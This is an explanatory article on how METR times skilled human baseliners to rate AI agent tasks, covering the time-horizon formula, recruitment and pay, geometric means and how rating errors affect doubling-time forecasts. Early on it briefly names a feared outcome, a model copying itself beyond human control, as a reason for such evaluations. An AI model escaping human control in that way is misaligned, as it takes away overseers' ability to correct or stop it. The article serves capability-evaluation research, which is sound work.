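# How human completion times are measured for AI agent tasks

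## What is a human baseline time, and what is it used for?

A human baseline time is how long skilled people take to finish a task that evaluators also give to an AI system. Evaluators use it to measure the task's difficulty, so a task that takes a competent programmer ten minutes counts as easier than one that takes the same programmer a day. Once every task has a baseline time, evaluators can describe an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. The best-documented work of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, whose researchers described the method in March 2025.

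An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, usually called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, edit files, read the results and continue for many steps without help. Agents are tested on self-contained computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a scoring program checks each result. People attempt the same tasks. METR calls these people baseliners and each recorded attempt a baseline, whether or not it succeeds. METR uses the successful baselines to compute one duration for each task, called its time rating. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

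METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person because benchmark scores had stopped working as a measure. A score of 60% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another, and new models soon come close to the maximum score on any given benchmark. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that could cover both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely answer a question about file names, and the agents of 2025, which could work through jobs of several hours. Safety evaluators want such a scale because many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capability. An agent that can carry out long work alone is also closer to the outcomes evaluators fear, such as a model copying itself beyond human control.

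### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds. One task, rated at three seconds, is to pick the shell script from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". METR wrote these tasks so that there would be some that models from before 2023 could pass.

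HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has 97 tasks, ranging from one minute to thirty hours. In a typical task, rated at 56 minutes, the agent must work out from example data files how to convert one format into the other, then write a Python script that does the conversion. The third suite, RE-Bench, has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering. In one, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing what the script does.

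A problem like that has no definite end, since the script could always run faster. METR therefore rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. HCAST tasks with a graded score instead have a target score, which the baseliners also had to reach. Under both methods, every attempt counts as either a success or a failure.

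### The time horizon

METR runs each agent several times on each task and then fits a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the task's time rating. For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the successful baseline times, found by averaging their logarithms and converting back. Logistic regression, the standard method for modeling yes-or-no outcomes, fits h and β for each agent to its successes and failures. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Its value is close to 0 for large negative numbers, close to 1 for large positive ones, and exactly ½ at zero.

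When a task's time rating t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the expression inside σ is zero for any β and the probability of success is ½. The value h is therefore the agent's 50% time horizon.

The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula makes the agent's odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, its odds are four to one (an 80% chance) on a half-hour task and one to four (20%) on an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose horizon at 80% reliability was four to six times shorter than at 50%.

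METR enters the human time t into the formula as a known number, with no allowance for error, whether it comes from several people, one person, or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) objects to this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Kwa and colleagues publish confidence intervals, which they obtain by resampling task families, tasks and the agents' runs. But they keep the human times fixed, so an error common to all those times would not change the width of the intervals.

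The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need, not the time the agent spends working. That human is closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to someone who already knows the project. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

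An even chance of success is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time therefore seems to leave out much of what makes a task hard for an AI agent.

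Using log t also assumes that going from three minutes to thirty is as big a step for an agent as going from thirty minutes to five hours, because both multiply the time by ten. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by allowing the relation between human time and AI difficulty to curve. The relation was nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The step from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than the step from thirty minutes to five hours, and a model's time horizon can grow quickly in that range without a matching gain in ability. This would be true even if every human time were measured perfectly.

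### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. Forecasters have used this doubling time at least as much as the horizons themselves.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and dropped 15, for a total of 228. It also revised the human times for 26 of the tasks it kept. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new suite, compared with 165 days with the older one.

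Even the larger suite's tasks were soon too short to measure new models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks driving the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take that figure literally because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. By May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

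Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

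### Constant and length-dependent errors

The formula shows why the effect of any errors in the human times depends on the pattern of those errors.

Suppose first that every time rating is wrong by the same factor c. A task that should have the rating t gets t′ = ct instead. Then log t = log t′ − log c, and putting this into the formula gives

p(success) = σ(β(log(ch) − log t′))

A constant error multiplies every human time by the same factor, and it multiplies every horizon by that factor too. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the agent still passes and fails the same tasks, so the regression fits just as well, but every horizon is also twice as long as it should be. The doubling time does not change, because a horizon that really went from one hour to two now appears to go from two hours to four over the same months.

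METR's 80% horizons are several times shorter than its 50% horizons, but the two double at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days respectively.

If measured horizons are all too long by a factor of c, models reach any given true horizon log₂ c doubling times later than the chart suggests. For a tenfold error, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the seven-month pace of the 2025 paper and about one year at the current pace. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that, even with measurements off by a factor of ten, the trend leads in under a decade to agents that can do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. A faster trend makes a constant error matter less for forecasts, but the error matters just as much for judging whether today's model can do a week's work.

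An error that changes with task length changes the reported doubling time. Such an error can be written as t′ = c·t^k, where t is the true time and t′ is the rated time. When k is 1, the error is a constant factor, and when k is above 1, the ratings exaggerate long tasks more than short ones. The same substitution turns a true horizon of h into a reported horizon of c·h^k. The logarithm of the reported horizon grows k times as fast as that of the true horizon, so the reported doubling time is the true one divided by k.

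The table shows three imaginary models, released a year apart, whose true horizons are 1, 4 and 16 hours. In the last two columns, the one-hour task is rated correctly but the longer tasks are not.

| Month of release | True horizon | Every human time doubled | Long tasks rated too long (k = 1.5) | Long tasks rated too short (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
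| 12 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours | 4 hours |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months | 12 months |

Kwa and colleagues may have found a real example of a stretched scale when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of problems from open-source software projects, where annotators had estimated how long each fix should take. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One explanation they offer is that the annotators had in mind a maintainer who knows the code, and so underestimated the time a contractor would need, especially for the easier problems. Underestimating short tasks stretches the scale just as overestimating long ones does. To explain the whole gap, the stretch would need a k of about 2, meaning that two problems that differ fourfold in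 contractor time would differ sixteenfold in the annotations. It seems unlikely that one bias would have so large an effect, and there may be other causes.

The January revision of METR's task suite had a similar effect on the trend, mostly because of the choice of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which shortened the doubling time.

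Real errors will rarely follow an exact power of t, but a rougher rule covers most cases. The number of doublings in the reported horizon equals the number in the true horizon plus the number in the error factor over the same range of task lengths. For example, if the true horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, it doubles four times, or once every six months. If the ratings are right for 1-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, the reported horizon grows from 1 hour to 32 hours. That is five doublings in the same two years, or one every 4.8 months.

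By this rule, errors in the human times have little effect on the long-run trend. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and o3's of 110 minutes are nearly twelve doublings apart, so a twofold drift in the human times across that range would change the doubling time by only about 8%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found something similar. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation that ErnestScribbler tried moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one bias. If METR's stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, the ratings for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

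The recent trend is much more sensitive to errors in the ratings. It covers only about three doublings, from Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours on the January suite to the working week of November 2026. If the ratings drifted to twice the correct length over that stretch, the doubling time would appear a quarter shorter. METR also has the fewest measured human times for tasks of this length.

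## Who is recruited, and how are their attempts timed?

Almost all of METR's measured human times between one minute and eight hours come from HCAST, so this section follows an HCAST attempt from recruitment to accepted time. *HCAST* (2025), by David Rein and colleagues at METR, describes 189 tasks and 563 human baselines that took more than 1,500 hours. The time-horizon paper uses about half of those tasks.

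### Finding people and matching them to tasks

About 140 people made the 563 attempts, roughly four each. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article that quotes the HCAST paper at length. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues report an average of about five years of relevant experience. The software engineers had more than the machine-learning and cybersecurity specialists, so times for security tasks tend to come from somewhat less experienced people.

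METR also advertised remote part-time work to skilled engineers anywhere in the world in *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice on the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand. Applicants did not need credentials. METR judged them on a paid sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about risks from AI, so this copy of the notice probably reached readers fairly close to METR's own circle. However, the sample task tested skill directly, regardless of whom the applicant knew.

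METR staff then decide by hand who attempts what. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Rein whose time should count, since different people take very different times to do the same job. Rein answered that timing a random person would reveal little, because such people do not do this work. METR wants people who would ordinarily do such tasks, and it tries to give each of them tasks in their own area. Sometimes it guesses wrong, and a capable engineer turns out never to have used a tool that the task depends on. Witkin quotes a similar admission from the HCAST paper that baseliners sometimes faced tasks "only loosely aligned" with their expertise.

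Filan pointed out that even if every match were perfect, timing only people who can do a task would not measure how rare that ability is. Most people can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand in a couple of minutes. Someone who knows how to solve a separable differential equation may need about the same time for that, but far fewer people know how. If METR times only people who can do each task, the two problems get similar ratings, although the differential equation seems much harder.

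Rein largely accepted this and said METR wants to factor expertise out. Other benchmarks already test whether models can answer questions that few people can answer, and models do very well on them but fail at long, ordinary jobs. Rein hopes the time competent people take better reflects the number of actions a task requires. A time rating therefore leaves out the years spent learning the subject, and a one-hour task in an obscure specialty counts the same as a one-hour task that any programmer could do.

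### Pay

According to the HCAST paper, METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth another $25 to $150 an hour. In a recruitment notice published after a pay rise, METR offers a base rate of $100 an hour and gives the bonus formulas. Anyone who completes a task gets a bonus of $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average to finish it. The fastest successful person gets a further $100 for each of those hours. For a task that takes four hours on average, the two bonuses are $200 and $400.

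On tasks with a graded score, METR gives the larger bonus to the person with the highest score. Baseliners therefore have a reason to keep improving their work after reaching the target, which may lengthen the recorded time. If nobody succeeds, METR splits the bonus evenly among those who tried.

### From the instructions to an accepted time

Baseliners work in Vivaria, an open-source platform on which METR also ran its agents, so people and agents face the same environment. In most cases they also get the same instructions, which range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and may include code, data or documentation. On graded tasks, METR tells them the target score.

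Baseliners may search the internet but may not use language models. Vivaria records their screens and audio, and METR staff review the recordings for cheating. METR asks baseliners to work quickly and lets them take breaks whenever they like.

The clock stops during breaks but otherwise covers everything, including reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Ten hours of work spread over three evenings would count as ten hours, but if a baseliner solves the problem in their head over dinner, that time isn't counted.

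In practice few attempts last that long, because METR paid for up to eight hours per task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the eight-hour limit as effectively a cut-off, with some exceptions. The limit is one reason METR has so few measured times for the longest tasks.

When the baseliner submits, the scoring program checks the result. METR discards the time if the attempt failed or the review found a problem, such as forbidden AI use. Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts and kept 286, on average between three and four for each task with a measured time. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times kept for it.

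### Two other protocols

For RE-Bench, METR recruited from the same pool of contractors and offered similar incentives, but told them to get the best score they could in eight hours. Their results therefore determine the threshold score that an agent must reach, not the task's time rating.

METR used a third method for SWAA because its tasks are so short. The usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app. The timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer, so it covers only reading the question and responding.

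Staff got one try at each multiple-choice question, to rule out guessing, but could retry fill-in-the-blank questions until they got the answer right or skipped it. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each of the others. It dropped five of the original 71 tasks because more than one person had failed them.

| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the tasks | Outside contractors | Outside contractors from the same pool | METR staff |
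| What they must do | Succeed as fast as possible | Get the best score in eight hours | Answer one question |
| What the clock covers | Reading, working and submitting, without breaks | A fixed eight hours | Reading the question and answering |
| What their results determine | The time rating | The score an agent must reach | The time rating |

The web app makes a large difference to the trend. If METR had timed SWAA in the usual way and added ten seconds to every task, GPT-2's horizon would have been about 12 seconds instead of two. There would then be about nine doublings between GPT-2 and o3's 110 minutes, compared with nearly twelve in the published results. OpenAI released the two models a little over six years apart, so the doubling time calculated from them alone would have been about eight months instead of just over six.

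RE-Bench also differs in letting its human participants use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores and therefore the passing threshold. If so, a contractor without AI would need more than eight hours to reach the threshold, so the eight-hour rating would be too low and agents would get too little credit for passing.

How much AI helps people depends on which model they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used the same kind of problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and the help of one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If baseliners may use AI, the human standard shifts with each new model,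 so a threshold from 2024 is hard to compare with one from 2026.

Banning AI keeps the standard steadier, but it is getting harder to do. In a separate study, METR paid open-source developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. METR found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the study as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread during 2025 (METR, 2026). HCAST's ban probably faces the same difficulty. Engineers who now rely on AI every day may also have become slower without it. If so, a baseline from 2026 would overstate the time a similar engineer needed in 2024. Tasks added later would then get longer ratings than equally hard tasks from the original set, and because METR has been adding mostly long tasks, this would make the doubling time look shorter than it is.

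### Time spent on instructions

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit the answer. They acknowledge that the sample is small, and only some of the recordings were of tasks this short, but a task rated at ten minutes may involve as little as two and a half minutes of actual work.

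Some of this reading belongs in the rating, since an engineer at work also has to read a bug report before fixing the bug, but learning how to submit an answer on METR's platform does not. An agent also has to do both, but it can read a page of instructions in seconds.

This overhead matters much more for short tasks than for long ones. If every HCAST task included five minutes of overhead, a task with five minutes of real work would be rated at ten minutes, twice what it should be. The rating for a task with four hours of real work would be only 2% too high, at four hours and five minutes.

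Suppose a model series' reported horizon grows from ten minutes to four hours and five minutes. That is 4.6 doublings, which take 32 months at seven months each. Without the five minutes of overhead in each rating, the real work grew from five minutes to four hours, or 5.6 doublings in the same 32 months. The true doubling time would be 5.8 months, so the overhead makes progress look slower than it was.

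The effect is reversed below one minute, because SWAA times contain almost no overhead. A model that moves from SWAA tasks to ten-minute HCAST tasks therefore seems to have gained one more doubling than it really did. The two effects nearly cancel over the whole trend from GPT-2 to o3, because the ratings at both ends are about right and only those in the middle are too long. So the overhead hardly changes the long-run doubling time, but it could hide part of an acceleration that began when models had horizons of a few minutes.

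Overhead that varies from task to task could explain some of the flat stretch that Fithian found, where two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, but probably not most of it. A task might get a longer rating only because its instructions are longer. But if real work makes up between 25% and 75% of the time, it varies by a factor of three among tasks with the same rating, while the flat stretch covers a factor of fifteen. A constant overhead would give short tasks of quite different difficulty similar ratings, so difficulty should climb faster than usual across that range, not level off.

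The recordings also showed that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding. Kwa and colleagues do not limit this finding to short tasks. If the share is about the same for tasks of every length, removing that time would shorten every horizon by about a quarter. The trend would then reach any given horizon about three months later if horizons double every seven months, or about six weeks later at the current pace. This correction is probably too large, because working engineers also look things up.

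### Objections to the sample

Witkin cites both findings from the recordings as strong evidence that the human times are inflated. METR also says on its results page that its times likely overestimate how long an expert would take, because its baseliners know much less about the task than a professional would in their day-to-day job. On METR's own code, contractors were several times slower than the people who maintain it. Witkin and METR disagree about what the overestimate implies.

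Witkin argues that the times cannot support any claim about how long tasks take "humans", or even software engineers in general. About three people attempted each task, they came from one social network, and many of the times came from the same individuals, so the times are not independent measurements. METR did not comment before the article appeared, but its researchers have answered much of this criticism elsewhere.

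One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, acknowledged that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Reasonable choices about how to define human times, including whom to use as baseliners, could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. The author argued that consistency mattered most because the paper's main purpose was to estimate a trend.

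Cost was the other constraint, so the team did as little baselining as it could while still getting a robust result. In a reply to the task contributor, one of the paper's authors said baselining cost over $150,000, not counting infrastructure.

An agent's horizon depends on many tasks, so random errors in their ratings partly cancel. Witkin's point about small numbers therefore matters less for horizons than for single tasks, where the confidence intervals for the human times may well be enormous, as Witkin expects. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%.

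That calculation cannot detect an error that all the baseliners share. If METR's contacts are generally faster or slower than other engineers, timing more of them would not reveal it. METR's appeal to consistency works here, but only if similar people attempted the short and long tasks. In that case, the shared error changes the horizons but not the trend.

Witkin doubts that they did equally well on both. Nobody can do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but a specialist might finish an eight-hour task in a fraction of the time a general engineer needs. If so, METR's time ratings for long tasks are too high relative to those for short tasks, and the true doubling time is longer than the published one. If METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test, that bias would have the opposite effect. Both biases are plausible, and they may offset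 each other.

Records of who attempted which task would help settle this. METR matched people to tasks by hand, so it should have these records, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data. With about four attempts per person, an analyst could compare the same people across tasks of different lengths and estimate how much of each rating reflects the person and how much reflects the task.

### Objections to the pay

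Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour while measuring how long they took. Only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so the average baseliner would have earned more by working slowly. Most software engineers are salaried and have no such incentive.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who dawdles for an hour could have spent that hour on another task. Suppose four people attempt a task at the rates in METR's notice, and one of them expects to finish but not to come first. By dragging the work out for another hour, this person earns $100 in wages and raises the group's average by 15 minutes, which adds $12.50 to the success bonus.

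Starting a new task instead earns the same $100 an hour, plus the success bonus if the attempt succeeds. For someone of average speed, the bonus is worth $50 per hour worked. Moving on therefore pays better if the chance of success on the next task is above one in four. Anyone with a real chance of coming first has even more to lose by slowing down.

Witkin's incentive therefore applies mainly to people who had no other task to go to, or who expected to fail at it. Some baseliners were probably in that position, since they averaged only about four attempts each. But Kwa and colleagues report that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early to reach tasks where they expected to earn more, which suggests that other tasks were usually available. Giving up early creates a different problem, because an abandoned attempt provides no successful completion time.

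METR suggests reading its times as those of a freelance contractor. On that reading, the comparison with salaried staff also matters less, because freelancers often bill by the hour.

None of this shows how large the effect of the pay was. A reader who commented on Witkin's article suggested predicting in writing how much faster a differently paid sample would be, then testing the prediction with METR or another research group. Even a small test would help, such as giving the same dozen tasks to all the baseliners and paying half of them by the hour and half a fixed fee per completed task. If the hourly group were slower by the same proportion on short and long tasks, METR could correct every horizon by one factor and the trend would not change. If people stretched out only the longer tasks, where an extra hour is easier to hide, the published doubling time would be too short.

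The incentive is more worrying where METR had no recording to check. The task contributor had to recruit and manage a playtester, someone who tries out a new task before METR accepts it. Both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for both their reports but remains uneasy about the arrangement. No baseliner completed the task, so METR based its estimate of the task's length mainly on the playtester's reported hours.

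## How are several people's times turned into one number?

Suppose three people complete the same task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 110 minutes. The median, or middle value, is 60. METR uses the geometric mean, which for n successful times is

G = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

For the three people above, G is the cube root of 432,000, or about 76 minutes. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back gives the same answer.

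One slow person has less influence on the geometric mean than on the arithmetic mean. If the slowest person had needed 480 minutes instead of 240, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 110 to 190 minutes and the geometric mean from 76 to 95. The median would have stayed at 60.

### Why METR uses the geometric mean

Kwa and colleagues explain that baseline times are roughly log-normal, so the geometric mean predicts AI models' success better than the arithmetic mean does.

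Times are log-normal if their logarithms follow a bell curve. People's times then differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes, so taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. On a task that typically takes an hour, nobody can be more than an hour faster, but some people will be several hours slower. This pattern tends to arise when many separate factors each multiply the time, such as knowing the right tool or misreading an error message.

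METR later checked the assumption by treating each baseline time as the task's true length multiplied by a log-normal random factor. The model fitted reasonably well with the same spread for every task, which is some evidence against Witkin's suggestion that people's times vary much more on long tasks than on short ones. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks because few of them have any measured times.

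The geometric mean's advantage in predicting AI success makes sense because the time-horizon formula uses log t, so errors matter on the log scale. For log-normal times, averaging the logarithms, as the geometric mean does, gives the most precise estimate of the center. An arithmetic mean of three times depends heavily on the slowest person, and one unusually slow attempt is weak evidence of how hard the task is for an AI agent.

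Kwa and colleagues also tried using only the fastest or only the slowest time on each task with at least two baselines, and found their results largely unchanged. But the fastest time is an unreliable stand-in for an expert's time because it tends to fall as more people attempt the task, which makes the task seem easier. With the spread METR measured, the fastest of two people typically takes about 64% of the median time, and the fastest of four about 45%.

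### The median time and the labor bill

METR leaves out failed attempts, so if times are log-normal, the geometric mean estimates the median time among people who would finish the task. The sample median estimates the same thing, but less precisely. With three people, its standard error on the log scale is about 16% larger, because it doesn't take into account how far away the other two times are. But one wildly wrong time cannot move it much.

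Anyone budgeting for many such jobs needs the arithmetic mean, because the geometric mean does not estimate the expected labor bill. The three people in the example worked 330 minutes in total, so an employer who paid each of them for the geometric mean of 76 minutes would leave more than 100 minutes unpaid.

For log-normal times, the two are related by

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the times. METR puts s at 0.78, which makes the mean about 36% longer than the median. METR has said that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%. The two figures are compatible, because the averages lie closer together in small groups and are identical for one person. For groups of three or four people, the log-normal model predicts a gap of 22% to 26%.

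If the gap is about the same for tasks of every length, switching would lengthen every horizon by about a quarter and would not change the doubling time. The choice would then matter mainly to someone who reads a horizon as an amount of paid work. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would cost an employer about twelve or thirteen hours of wages on average.

### How uncertain a rating is

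The uncertainty of a rating depends on s and on the number of people. One person's log time has variance s². The sum of n independent log times has variance ns², and dividing that sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n². The average therefore has variance s²/n, and its standard error is

SE = s/√n

Adding or subtracting on the log scale is the same as multiplying or dividing in minutes. The range around a rating G therefore runs from G ÷ exp(z × SE) to G × exp(z × SE), where z is 1.28 for an 80% range and 1.96 for a 95% range.

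The table applies this to a task rated at one hour, using METR's spread of 0.78. With that spread, a person one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 2.2 times as long, close to the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler used for the spread between people.

| Successful baselines | Standard error (log scale) | 80% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 22 min to 2 h 43 min | 13 min to 4 h 37 min |
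| 2 | 0.55 | 30 min to 2 h 2 min | 20 min to 2 h 57 min |
| 3 | 0.45 | 34 min to 1 h 47 min | 25 min to 2 h 25 min |
| 4 | 0.39 | 36 min to 1 h 39 min | 28 min to 2 h 9 min |

Going from one person to two reduces the standard error more than going from two to four. Halving it takes four times as many people, which is expensive when each may need a full day.

METR averages between three and four successful baselines per measured HCAST task, but many tasks have fewer. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, puts the typical number at two or three, and a METR researcher replied that there are often zero to two. A few tasks with many baselines may account for the higher average. With two or three people, the 95% range for a task's time extends by a factor of about 2.4 to 3 in each direction, so METR cannot reliably tell a one-hour task from a two-hour task.

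Even these ranges rely on a value of s that METR estimated from many tasks together. If s were estimated from only the three times of 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the usual small-sample method (Student's t) would give a 95% range from about five minutes to 17 hours. With METR's value of s, the range is about half an hour to three hours. Witkin is right that a single task's own data leave an enormous range. The narrower range is justified only if people's times differ by similar ratios from task to task, as METR's check suggests they do.

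### How noisy times flatten the curve

Random errors in the ratings do not simply make the fitted success curve less certain. They also make it flatter.

A hypothetical agent completes every task with a true length under two hours and fails every longer one. With perfect ratings, its 50% and 80% horizons would both be two hours. If instead one person timed each task, with METR's spread, and the suite had equal numbers of tasks at every length on a log scale, the agent would pass only 81% of the tasks rated at one hour. The other 19% would really take more than two hours, but the person who attempted them happened to be fast. The agent would also pass 19% of the tasks rated at four hours, because those are really shorter than two.

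The 50% horizon would still be two hours, because errors in the two directions balance there. But the 80% horizon would fall to about 62 minutes, even though the agent never fails a task that truly takes that long. With three people per task, the 80% horizon would be about 82 minutes. Noisy human times therefore make agents look less reliable on shorter tasks than they are.

Real agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on METR's original suite is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling divides an agent's odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Raising the odds from even (a 50% chance) to four to one (an 80% chance) takes 2.3 halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

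Timing errors probably explain only a small part of that gap. Removing these errors would shrink the gap from fivefold to about 4.3-fold if one person had timed each task, or to about 4.7-fold if three people had. These figures come from a rough calculation that approximates the effect of log-normal errors on a logistic curve.

Much of the rest comes from real differences between tasks. Two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent, and this also flattens the curve. Anyone who gives an agent an unfamiliar one-hour task might pick a hard one, so an 80% horizon should reflect these differences, but not METR's errors in timing people.

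Errors in the measured times are hard to separate from real differences in difficulty without the individual baseline times. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* didn't have those times, so it let difficulty vary among tasks of the same length but treated every time rating as exact. Any timing error therefore counted as a difference in difficulty. The reanalysis put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, at 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

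A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models, not shorter. That model treated measured and estimated times separately and calculated the horizons only from tasks with measured times. The statistician thought this probably explained much of the disagreement, though the choice of data also raised many of the 50% horizons. An 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats errors in the human times, far more than the rough calculation above suggests.

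### When more tasks cancel the noise

Independent errors in the task ratings largely cancel out in the 50% horizon if enough tasks are close to that length. Suppose three people timed each task, giving each rating a standard error of 0.45. If 30 tasks near an agent's horizon count equally, the combined error is roughly 0.45/√30, or about 8%. With only five such tasks, it is about 20%.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much the variation in baseline times affected their forecast. They multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of those times, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. One of them later wrote for METR that this had minimal impact on the results.

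If one person times each task, a suite of 2,000 tasks gives the same flattened curve as a suite of 200, only with narrower confidence intervals. Correcting the flattening requires more people per task, or a statistical model that allows for the error in each rating.

The errors also don't cancel at the upper end of the suite. A very long rating is more likely to come from a shorter task with slow baseliners than from an even longer task with fast ones, because the suite has few even longer tasks. Suppose true task lengths are log-normal with a median of one hour, and about two-thirds lie between eight minutes and seven and a half hours. If one person takes 16 hours on a task, the best guess for its true length is about 11 hours. If three people's times have a geometric mean of 16 hours, the best guess is 14 hours.

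An agent that passes half the tasks with one-person ratings of 16 hours would therefore get a 16-hour horizon when its true horizon is about 11 hours. The problem arises only for the most capable models, because similar numbers of tasks are overrated and underrated around a horizon in the middle of the suite. METR thinks correcting for it could shorten frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

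Fitting one slope for all agents, instead of a separate slope for each, reduces this problem. When a model can do all but the hardest tasks in the suite, few tasks remain to show how fast its success rate falls, so noisy ratings can easily distort a slope fitted to that model alone. A shared slope also draws on data from the other models. In METR's tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the shared-slope version was much less sensitive to noise in the ratings. Across models, it also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other versions tried. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and also found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on almost every measure.

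## What happens to failed and abandoned attempts?

METR averages only the successful baselines. On HCAST, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts, or 62%. On SWAA, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, so excluding unsuccessful attempts matters much less there.

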